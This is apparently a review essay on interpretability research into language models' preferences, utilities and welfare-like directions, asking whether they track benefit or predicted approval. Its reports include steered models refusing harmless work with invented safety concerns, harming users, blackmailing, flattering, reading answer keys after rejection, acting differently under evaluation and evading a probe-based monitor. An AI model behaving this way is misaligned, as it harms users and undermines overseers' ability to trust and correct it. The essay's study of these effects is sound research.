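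Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Linear probes predicted the average and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations on that outcome alone, and the formula turned these into predicted choices. As models grew, the probes' accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. This suggests that large models compute something like a ranking when they process an outcome, rather than just producing consistent answer letters.

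But we can't tell what the ranking is based on from its coherence, just as we couldn't for the moral labels that base models produced by themselves. If a model chose whatever the man would like best, praise and the warning would swap their values of μ, and the ranking would still be coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular American politicians and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. So the method also recovers rankings that a model attributes to someone else.

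In the other experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played people with profiles from US census data. The trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. By design, its utilities then matched the simulated assembly's preferences fairly closely. Someone who saw only the fitted utilities could not have known that the model had been trained to match them.

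A variant of the method asks about experiences instead of outcomes. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how Ren and colleagues inserted pairs of conversations into a model's context as though it had taken part in them, then asked which had made it happier. Probes in twelve models predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers (84.6%). Ren and colleagues took this as evidence that the utilities are more than an artefact of the output text. Williams argues that such tests don't adequately distinguish states that work like pleasure and displeasure from preferences, value judgments or role-play. The tests also don't isolate predicted approval, since a conversation with a grateful user both went well and pleased the user.

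### Utilities, professed values and effort

A model's utilities can conflict with the values it professes. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country X:

utility of N lives = a ln(N) + b

Here a measures how much the number of lives matters, and b measures how much the model favours that country. GPT-4o's choices imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

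The size of such an exchange rate is easy to misread. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is:

N = exp[ (b for Japan − b for the US) / a ]

With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 between the two values of b gives a rate of about ten. With a = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 gives the same rate. So a high rate can come from a strong bias between countries, or from a slight bias in a model that barely responds to how many people are saved.

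In either case, the result counts against the view that a model's choices follow what most people would approve of, since most people would presumably want the model to value the lives equally, as it may say it does. It counts at least as much against the view that the choices follow what is good. The utilities also seem to contain something else, perhaps associations from the training text that neither view would predict.

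It is also unclear whether models use these utilities outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted choices left out of the fit with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would bring about an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

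| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse when something in the prompt called for it, but their own rankings of the outcomes had no detectable effect. They did respond to outcomes that nearly everyone condemns, which Zhou and Ackerman chose because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them. This is consistent with a model that responds to strong disapproval but little to the rest of its ranking. However, in three of the four subject areas, both the high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives, so a model that valued the outcomes had good reason to write well for both.

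Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave models' choices more direct consequences by having 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models preferred technical jobs to real estate, explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to badly written ones. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. Some, including a preference for leisure, don't follow from the training objectives. The preference for leisure is hard to explain as an attempt to please users, who presumably want the work done, but it may come from imitating people.

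A single ranking may also be too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested choices about facts, jokes and whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable accident, and found that several hidden rankings together predicted them better than one. We would expect this if a model sometimes chose by benefit and sometimes by approval, but also if it switched between any other two standards. The result is therefore consistent with separate estimates of what is good and what people would approve of, but doesn't show that models have them.

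### The Valence-Assent Axis

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for the main way in which activations vary while a model gives its opinion, instead of fitting a probe to its choices. They showed Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked it to support or oppose each one. They then ran principal component analysis on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, using 134 of the statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often.

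At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. It isn't surprising that this was the largest difference, since the data were balanced between support and opposition. Steering along the component also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines, even though the answers in that task were the letters M and N instead of A and B.

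Lu and colleagues then derived two more axes in the same way. For a *valence* axis, the model judged whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative. For a *truth* axis, it judged whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" were right or wrong. Scores on the opinion axis correlated at 0.964 with those on the valence axis and at 0.995 with those on the truth axis. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model represents "what is good" and "what is true" on a shared dimension, which they named the *Valence-Assent Axis*.

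These correlations are between scores, which can correlate even when the axes differ. Suppose a toy model's activations are (2, 2) whenever it is about to answer positively and (−2, −2) whenever it is about to answer negatively. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but they give every item the same score, so their scores correlate perfectly. In Qwen2.5-14B, the opinion axis itself correlated at 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. Both values are far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they mean only that the axes partly overlap.

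The name "truth axis" is also doubtful. Lu and colleagues checked whether scores in the alphabet task predicted the correct answer or the model's answer. The table gives the AUROC of both predictions for five of the eight models.

| Model | Share of its answers that were correct | AUROC for its own answers | AUROC for the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
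| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In seven of the eight models, the scores predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the correct ones. Gemma got about half the questions wrong, and the scores matched its answers perfectly. In the largest model, however, the scores were almost perfectly correct even when its answers weren't.

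These results suggest a simpler reading, in which the axis encodes something like "yes". Each task that produced an axis asked for one of two verdicts, and the favourable verdict (support, positive or right) was also the affirmative one. The steering results fit this reading too. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it agreed, though nothing about that claim is good, and justified its answer by writing that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent, and predict that it will matter little for a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which doesn't ask for a verdict.

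The axis probably has something to do with positive associations as well as assent. When the model had to choose between two words with no question attached, steering shifted its choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". The list also included words like "gain", which don't express agreement as "correct" does. The directions for moral value, grammar and price that Cho and colleagues studied also overlapped. A question such as "Is this harmful?" would help separate assent from positive associations, because answering "yes" to it gives an unfavourable verdict.

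An assent axis would be a misleading measure of either value or approval. The score should be low when someone asks the model whether praising the man's plan is good for him, because the correct answer is no, and high when someone asks whether he will enjoy the praise, because the correct answer is yes. A researcher who asked only the first question would think the axis tracked benefit, and one who asked only the second would think it tracked approval.

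### The preference vector

The study of task choices by Gilg and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because their probe reads the activations for one task at a time, with no choice or verdict in the prompt. They took 6,000 tasks from five sources, including real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B from Google and Qwen-3.5-122B from Alibaba, choose between two tasks at a time, and turned the choices into utilities with the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then fitted a probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of the user's message, and used 1,000 more to tune it and 1,000 to test it. The probe's weights are called the *preference vector*.

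| | Correlation with utilities of unseen tasks | Same, for topics left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe could do well here by detecting a task's topic. If the model tends to choose mathematics tasks, a direction for "this is mathematics" will predict many of its choices. The second column makes this explanation less likely, since a probe fitted without any mathematics tasks still predicted preferences among them.

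As a further check, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the same utilities, using the output of a *text encoder*, a separate model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. The second probe should do as well as the original if content is enough to predict the utilities. It did worse for both models, and the gap widened for topics left out of the fitting. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's output may also contain some evaluative information, since evaluations are useful for modelling language in general.

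This baseline controls well for topic and wording, but not for approval. Gemma and Qwen were trained on what people want from an assistant, so they may well estimate approval better than a text encoder does. A probe that read this estimate would also beat the baseline.

The probe's scores also changed with what the model was supposed to like. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", changes in the scores of cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose them. In a subtler test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a particular subject. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

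True and false statements gave a similar result. When Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma to say various statements, the true ones scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher on average than the false ones. When they told the model in a prompt that it was a compulsive liar, the false ones scored higher by almost as much. The direction therefore seems to encode something closer to whether saying the statement suits the character the model is playing, not truth as such.

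#### Steering and ablation

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues presented Gemma with two tasks, adding the vector to the activations for one and subtracting it from those for the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the task with the vector added about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but the effect is far too large to be explained by that choice.

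The same method failed on Qwen, so the causal evidence so far comes only from Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest effect on Qwen's choices was about a fifteenth of the effect on Gemma's, and much stronger steering didn't help. Yet the Qwen probe predicted utilities better than the Gemma probe did. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering may have failed because Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts. Earlier work has found such models harder to steer.

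Even in Gemma, the vector isn't necessary for choosing. When Gilg and colleagues ablated it, 98–99% of the model's choices stayed the same, compared with 75–96% when they ablated random directions. The model may spread the relevant information over many directions, or removing one direction out of more than 5,000 may be too small a change to matter. Other directions also predicted the utilities of familiar kinds of task, though only the original one worked well on new topics. For the use claim, the model's choices respond to steering with the vector, but it is unclear how much they normally depend on it.

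### What changes under an evil persona

The most informative experiment uses a character called Damien Kross, whose prompt describes him as enjoying cruelty for its own sake and finding constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They wrote a ready-made answer to each request into the model's turn and recorded the probe's score at the end of the answer. The table gives the average score in Gemma for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

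| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the default persona, the preference vector and the text encoder both rated the harmless tasks higher. Under the evil persona, the preference vector rated the harmful tasks higher and the text encoder didn't. Under a third persona, an AI that believes it has experiences of its own, the vector still rated the harmless tasks higher, but by a smaller margin, so adding a persona doesn't by itself reverse the ratings.

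The tasks and answers were the same in both conditions, which makes the reversal useful for deciding what the vector could represent.

| What the vector might represent | Should the order reverse? |
|---|---|
| What is good for the people affected | No |
| What people in general approve of | No |
| What the character wants | Yes |
| What the author of the prompt wants | Yes |
| Which answers fit the conversation so far | Yes |

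The vector reverses for threatening letters when the model plays the villain Damien Kross. Most people disapprove of such letters whichever persona the model adopts, so the vector is not a fixed estimate of population approval. It is also a poor candidate for a representation of what is good for the victim, because a threatening letter does him just as much harm when a villain writes it. The reversal supports the claim of Gilg and colleagues that the vector is evaluative in their sense, which concerns what is favourable to the model itself.

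The reversal is uncertain evidence because it appeared cleanly only in Gemma and only at the end of the ready-made answer. At the end of the user's message, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank in both models but didn't change sign, and the text encoder distinguished the two kinds of task better than the preference vector did. In Qwen, the gap also shrank without changing sign at the end of the answer. Under a different prompt, which required the model to always lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements switched places, so the features a text encoder picks up are sometimes enough to produce a reversal.

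#### How far the vector carries over to other characters

Gilg and colleagues also measured the evil persona's preferences by having it choose between tasks. Its utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. When the probe fitted to the assistant was applied to activations from the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. If the probe had still been predicting the assistant's preferences, this correlation should have been negative too. They repeated the test for every ordered pair among seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker. Each time, the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between the two personas' utilities.

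The transfer between personas is far from complete. When a probe fitted to one non-assistant persona was applied to another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the preferences of the persona it was applied to, but at 0.67 with those of the persona it was fitted to. A probe fitted to the mathematician therefore tends to rate tasks somewhat as the mathematician would, even when the model is playing someone else. Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract, but in the latest version they claim only that some preference information transfers.

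Probes transferred to some characters created by further training but not others. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the ordinary assistant beat the baseline for all eleven trained characters, including one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. That character's preferences correlated at −0.14 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at +0.25 with them. Transfer almost vanished when Gilg and colleagues then trained Qwen to be a sadist. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the assistant's. Probes fitted and tested on the same character reached 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. This training apparently gave the model a new way of representing preferences instead of reversing the old one. The assistant's probe would therefore have been almost useless for monitoring the sadist's preferences.

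### The compliance objection

A person who writes a prompt describing a cruel character presumably wants cruel answers. The preference vector might therefore track what the person writing the prompt wants, which a model trained to please its users would have good reason to represent. The vector would then be an estimate of rater approval, with that person as the rater.

Gilg and colleagues discuss a related idea, that the vector merely increases compliance with the persona prompt. Their best argument against it is that the effect of steering depends on where they add the vector. When they add it to a harmless task and subtract it from a harmful one, the evil persona picks the harmless task, against its instructions. If the vector increased compliance, adding it anywhere should push the evil persona towards harmful tasks.

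This is good evidence against a general compliance signal, but not against an estimate of how much the author wants each particular task. If the vector represents such an estimate, adding it to the harmless task makes the model represent that task as the one the author wants, and a model that selects tasks to please the author would choose it. The steering would override the estimate the model had formed from the prompt, so the choice would go against the prompt. Both accounts therefore predict what Gilg and colleagues observed.

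Their other arguments vary in how well they deal with this version of the objection:

- Steering still worked when the persona prompt came in an earlier message. But a model that estimates what a user wants should take earlier messages into account.
- The vector followed the model's preferences when instructions conflicted, as when the model was supposed to love mathematics but hate cheese and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The instructions don't determine how to weigh the two. However, anyone guessing what the author wants would also have to weigh them somehow.
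- Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe without any persona prompt. They grant that this isn't empirical evidence, because what the default assistant prefers could still correlate with compliance.
- The eleven trained characters in Llama had no persona prompt at all, so the vector can't depend entirely on one. This is more of a problem for the objection, since the prompt no longer says what kind of answer its author is hoping for. But the further training may itself have taught the model what kind of answer is wanted.
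- With strong steering on open-ended requests, the default assistant refused harmless tasks at the negative end, citing invented safety concerns. At the positive end it turned down work that it considered beneath it.

The last of these is the hardest to explain as approval. Few users would like to hear that their request is beneath the assistant, so a signal for "the user wants this" shouldn't produce such an answer. The answer sounds more like a character with a high opinion of its own preferences. But this evidence is a few selected examples, and strong steering can push activations into combinations that never occur in normal use.

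Gilg and colleagues write that their evidence weighs against simple compliance with a persona prompt, but not against every explanation that involves following instructions or how prominent a task is in the context. Prominence might matter if a direction marks the task that the conversation is about to turn to. Steering along that direction would then control choices even though the direction doesn't represent an evaluation. The probe's success on single tasks makes this less likely, though a model can also predict from a single request whether it will carry it out or refuse.

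The main gap is that Gilg and colleagues compared the preference vector with a text encoder and with the default assistant's preferences, but not with the model's own estimate of how pleased the user would be if it did each task. Their persona prompts couldn't have separated preference from predicted approval, because a prompt such as "you adore cheese" both describes the character's taste and indicates what the prompt's author wants to see.

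## Directions tied to reward and to how well things are going

The preference vector is hard to interpret partly because the persona prompts also indicated what their author wanted. One way to avoid this problem is to reward a model for choices that nobody has an opinion about, and look for a direction that separates rewarded choices from punished ones. Other researchers have looked for directions that track whether a task is going well or what a character feels. None of these researchers claim that models consciously experience anything.

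### A maze made of neutral emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to navigate a maze whose squares were emoji of office objects. Each prompt gave the model's location and the emoji on the four neighbouring squares, and the model replied with a compass direction. One emoji earned a reward, another earned a punishment, and a third was almost neutral. *functional-wellbeing*, Africa's replication of the study, gives their values as +20, −10 and −0.1 points. *How's it going?* calls the rewarded emoji "Gold" and the punished one "Mold", but the models never saw these words.

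After training the small model Qwen3-4B, they computed a difference in means for each:

v(Gold) = mean(x, paths ending on Gold) − mean(x, all other paths)

v(Mold) = mean(x, paths ending on Mold) − mean(x, all other paths)

The two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.85. Part of this comes from the formula. If the three kinds of ending count equally and their average activations are equally far apart, the formula gives a cosine of −0.5, even though Gold and Mold are no more opposed to each other than either is to the neutral ending. Africa got −0.54 for Qwen3-4B, barely more opposed than equal spacing would produce, but −0.86 for the larger Qwen3-14B. A Llama model that hadn't mastered the maze gave +0.09. Han and his co-authors also calculated each direction by subtracting only the average for the neutral endings. Equal spacing would then give +0.5, but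 the directions were still opposed, so the opposition is probably real.

They then steered models with these directions on tasks that had nothing to do with mazes. Adding the Mold direction had four effects:

- When asked about its own state, the model gave answers that another language model rated as more negative.
- While reasoning, it fell into loops of self-doubt, interrupting sound steps to announce mistakes.
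- When asked whether its answer to a factual question was correct, it gave "True" a lower probability.
- It refused more requests, including harmless ones.

Adding the Gold direction did the opposite. The effects also appeared in models that had never trained on the maze, including base models. Han and colleagues conclude that the training used an existing direction, which they call the *functional welfare axis*. In their view, it tracks whether the model is succeeding or failing at what it is trying to do.

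The results held in controls that swapped which emoji earned the reward and changed the model's size, its family and the reinforcement learning algorithm. They also largely held when supervised training on examples replaced reinforcement learning, so the direction isn't specific to reward. It may have more to do with whether training encouraged a move.

### Did the maze remove approval?

People don't have moral views about a picture of a ruler, so the maze avoids both the moral content that complicates studies based on ETHICS and popular opinion about the options. But a reward is a form of positive feedback, and a model might associate it with being approved of.

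The training procedure in the maze used a numerical reward to adjust the model's weights and didn't show the model any praise. This makes it less likely that the training itself taught the model to represent a pleased judge. However, if the direction existed before the maze training, we can't tell from the maze what it represented before that training. Text written by people contains many characters who expect criticism and who apologise, doubt their answers and hesitate to commit themselves. A direction for expected disapproval could therefore produce the same four steering effects as a direction for failure.

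Better evidence would come from measuring what the direction tracks without steering. The Gold direction was more active on correct answers than on incorrect ones in both school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. But Williams points out that in the mathematics test, the researchers measured the activations immediately after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". If that feedback was accurate, a direction representing "the user has just approved" would also have tracked correctness perfectly.

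Even a measure that tracked only success would not measure what is good, because a model can succeed at a task that harms the user. For example, the man with the doomed shop might ask for a business plan that will impress his bank, and getting the loan could leave him worse off.

| What happens | Does the model reach its goal? | Is it good for him? | Does he approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds the bug in his program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
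| It writes a plan that wins him a ruinous loan | Yes | No | Yes |
| It fails to write a convincing plan, and the bank turns him down | No | Yes | No |
| It gives the right answer to his sums, but he insists it is wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

A welfare axis, as Han et al. define it, should match the first column of answers. In the second and third rows, it would then match what the person would approve of but not what is good for him. In the fourth, it would match what is good for him, but only because the goal happened to be useful.

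*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* raises the further problem that the axis combines monitoring success with reacting to failure. A person can know that they are losing at chess without becoming discouraged. If a researcher steers a failing model towards Gold and the model stops doubting itself, it may have become calmer about failing, or it may now represent itself as succeeding. Only the second would be a change in its estimate of how things are going.

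### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar estimate without training a model on a maze. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for roughly how much reward to expect from the current position, not how good something is for anyone.

They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a musical instrument. The player gets only +1 or −1 as feedback, with up to five attempts per paragraph. At some point the player works out the criterion and then satisfies it on the first try. Qwen3-8B read these conversations, and Jiang and his co-authors recorded its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery:

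value axis = mean(x, after the criterion is met) − mean(x, before it is met)

If the criterion is a dash and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the words after the dash count as high value and the words before it as low value.

The axis distinguished the two kinds of words with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria that hadn't been used to build it. But a direction that tracked position could also do well on this test, because words after the dash come later in the paragraph whatever the criterion is. The other tests are more convincing because position can't easily explain their results.

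Qwen answered 455 competition mathematics questions and was then asked whether each answer was correct. "Yes" scored higher than "no" on the value axis, but when the question was whether the answer was *incorrect*, "no" scored higher. This suggests that the value axis isn't just a direction for "yes". A similar check would have been useful for the Valence-Assent Axis. The score on the value axis also fell just before the model interrupted itself with words like "Wait".

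Steering gave matching results. Pushing the activations towards high value made Qwen more likely to predict that its partial solutions would succeed, less likely to change its approach, and led it to write shorter programs with fewer comments. Pushing towards low value led to more backtracking and long, rambling comments. The axis seems to affect how confidently the model continues with its current approach.

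#### Working code and presentable code

Jiang and colleagues also compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with versions they altered in four ways. The originals scored higher on the axis on average in every case, but the size of the difference varied.

| Alteration | Does the program still work? | How well the axis separated the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled lines | Usually not | Best |
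| Variable names replaced by single letters | Yes | Second best |
| Logical bugs | No | Less well |
| Syntax errors | No | Less well |

Renaming variables makes a program unpleasant to read but doesn't change what it does. If the axis measured whether the code would work, the renamed version should have scored about the same as the original and the buggy versions much lower. The actual scores match how bad the code looks more closely than whether it works. A reader glancing at the code might give similar ratings, so this result fits predicted approval better than success. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the axis partly tracks how unusual the text is. Jiang and his co-authors suggest that bugs are harder to detect because they leave the code looking much the same.

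#### Making "grapefruit" valuable

In another experiment, they trained 50 copies of the model to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The training used *direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The chosen word had the highest score on the value axis in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. The increase carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word. The trained models also wrote fewer comments in their programs when told to use the word in variable names.

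The change in score can't reflect what is good for people or what they generally approve of, because writing "grapefruit" makes nobody better off and people's opinion of the word stayed the same. The axis seems to respond to whatever training has encouraged, which might make it useful for finding out what a model has learned to pursue. But it also makes the axis a poor measure of the user's good, since training that encouraged flattery would presumably raise the score for flattery too.

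#### A second axis for likely approval

The same conversations gave a second direction, the *boundary axis*. It compares the first paragraph after the discovery with the paragraph in which the player made the discovery. Both paragraphs satisfy the criterion, but the player wrote the discovery paragraph before getting any positive feedback.

After the word training, the value axis in ten of the trained models ranked the preferred word highest 36% of the time when the word was in the assistant's answer, up from 24%, but only 20% of the time when it was in the user's list, up from 19%. The boundary axis ranked it highest more often than before training in both places. Steering a word in the user's list along the boundary axis made the original model choose it 44% of the time instead of 38%, but steering along the value axis didn't make the model choose it more often.

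Jiang and his co-authors interpret the value axis as confidence in the assistant's own course of action, and the boundary axis as a general notion of how good something is, which they explain as how likely it is to earn the user's approval. That explanation equates goodness with approval. The two are the same in the guessing game, where a good paragraph is by definition one that gets +1. Comparing the axes still shows that confidence in one's own progress can vary separately from the attractiveness of an option, but it doesn't distinguish options that are attractive because people will like them from options that are attractive because they will help people.

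The value axis has its own connection to approval. Its high-value words come after the player has done what the judge wants, so they also mark the point at which a +1 becomes likely. Two results outside the game are ambiguous for the same reason:

- On real user prompts, the lowest scores went to requests like "is Taiwan China?" and the highest to requests to extract facts in a fixed format. The base version of the model showed no such pattern. The model may be less sure how to answer political questions, or it may expect any answer to displease someone.
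- A larger model, trained to behave differently when it detects an evaluation, scored evaluation prompts higher on an axis built in the same way. Jiang and his co-authors suggest that the model may associate evaluations with reward, or that evaluations may simply have clearer criteria for success.

### Failure and rejection

In a conversation, the evidence that a model has failed is often a message from someone saying so. That message conveys both failure and disapproval, so it is hard to know which of them the model responds to.

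Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B without steering it. Several indicators of frustration rose, and the model became more likely to break rules, including a rise of 38 percentage points in how often it read an answer key. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even when the trained and untrained models received the same conversation history.

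Jhaveri and his co-authors explain this by suggesting that rejection lowers the model's sense of how well it is doing relative to its goals. That is plausible, but if one of those goals is to please the user, rejection is itself a failure, whether or not the answer was right. A model without that goal might also become frustrated, because it takes the rejection as evidence that its answer was wrong. Either model would then have an understandable reason to read the answer key.

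The same difficulty affects a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found in 25 models. As Jhaveri and colleagues describe it, the direction responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Steering along it made models that almost never harmed the user do so in 25–75% of trials, even when the harmful option offered them nothing. A fear direction added at the same strength had no such effect, so the result isn't just caused by disturbing the activations or by negative emotion in general. Without steering, however, the model never took the harmful option, even in contexts that activated the pain direction.

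If the direction represents what is good for anyone, it represents what is good for the model or the character it is playing. The steering result gives us reason not to assume that such a direction will also protect the user. The man may end up worse off when the model's estimate of its own welfare changes, even though nothing else about his situation has changed.

### Whose emotions?

The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from stories, so they started out as representations of characters' feelings. Their main dimension of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a broadly similar arrangement in a base model from another family, so post-training on human ratings can't be the only source of this arrangement.

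This dimension is related to the functional welfare axis, but how closely depends on the measure. The replication cites an R² of 0.948 for the alignment between the two, while Williams gives a cosine similarity of only 0.12. Both figures can be right if the R² compares how the two axes score a set of emotions and the cosine similarity compares the directions of the axes. Two axes can give similar scores without having similar directions, as with the Valence-Assent Axis.

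Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly these directions affect the model's preferences by converting its choices among activities into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another would be chosen over it about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the directions that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most when used for steering.

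The activities don't separate approval from benefit. "Be trusted with something important to someone" had a rating of 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings had 583. These two activities differ both in how much good they do and in how people judge them.

#### A happy user in danger

A variant of the painkiller test comes closer to separating the two. A user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol writes that they feel great, that all their pain is gone, and that they would like help getting more. The higher dose is life-threatening, but the user is equally cheerful in both versions. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for the higher dose, even while the model was still reading the user's message.

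This is good evidence that the model represents the danger separately from the user's present satisfaction. The direction didn't just track the mood the user expressed, and it didn't track what the user wanted, since they wanted more of the drug in both cases. As in the simpler test, though, the direction could be tracking how people in general would react. The prompt also contains facts about a dose, and a representation of "dangerous dose" would be enough to activate the direction without any overall estimate of the user's good.

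The same directions represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories, depending on who is speaking or about to speak, so they aren't tied to one person's welfare. In eight prompts chosen so that the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those at the start of the reply. Activations at the start of the reply were much better at predicting the emotional tone of the rest of it.

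The "loving" direction seems to represent affection, which can lead someone to warn a friend or to tell them what they want to hear. In one of these prompts, a user has just put their entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a colleague recommended. The direction became more active as the model began its reply, which opened with concern about the decision. That is consistent with caring about the user's good, even when doing so might upset them. But steering further towards "loving" makes the model more sycophantic, as Williams notes in discussing these experiments. If the direction were an estimate of what is good for the user, or a motive to promote it, strengthening it shouldn't make the model flatter them.

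A simple scale from pleasant to unpleasant doesn't explain the effects on behaviour either. Steering towards "desperate" raised the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%, but steering towards "happy" or "sad" lowered it.

### Functional wellbeing

Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier, and they present their results more fully in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*. They use several measures of *functional wellbeing*, which means behaving as though some experiences were good for the model and others bad. Besides the comparisons, they ask the model to rate its happiness from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the comparisons and ratings correlated at 0.47 on average, and they agreed more closely in more capable models.

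The researchers also estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Here are some of the average scores:

| Type of conversation | Functional wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Providing therapy | +0.75 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 |
| Doing tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Writing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
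| User attempting to get around the model's safeguards | −1.63 |

These scores are supposed to represent what is good for the model, and they are a poor guide to what is good for the user. A person in crisis may benefit more from a careful answer than someone whose program has a bug, yet the crisis conversations score much lower. The scores may reflect how unhappy the situation is rather than how much the model's answer helps.

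Approval explains some of the pattern. Models score higher when users thank them and lower when users berate them. Attempts to get around safeguards might score low because the model will refuse and annoy the user. The score for text written for search engines is harder to explain this way, since the user presumably wants the text, although people in general have a low opinion of it. The conversations differ in too many ways to tell from the scores which of these matters.

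In a third measure, the model has a tool for ending the conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests that a model could end conversations about certain topics, and report being unhappy about those topics, because it has learned that they are inappropriate. The measure would then reflect what developers disapprove of. Ren and colleagues could predict the comparisons from activations, but they didn't steer along the directions they found, so it is unknown whether these directions affect the decision to end a conversation.

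They did intervene on the models' inputs, using reinforcement learning to produce passages of text that models strongly preferred, which they call *euphorics*. One describes warm sunlight, fresh bread, laughing friends and a cup of tea. Although the training used only the models' choices between options, the passages also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness. In some contrived settings, models chose a passage like this over saving a human life. Their measured preference in these cases matched neither what would be far better for the person nor what almost everyone would approve of more.

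## How models represent what people approve of

A model can estimate value and approval separately only if it estimates both. Evidence that models represent approval therefore meets one requirement of the independence claim. This evidence also makes it more plausible that the directions researchers have found, which seem to track what is good, track predicted approval instead.

### What is right, what people do and what people approve of

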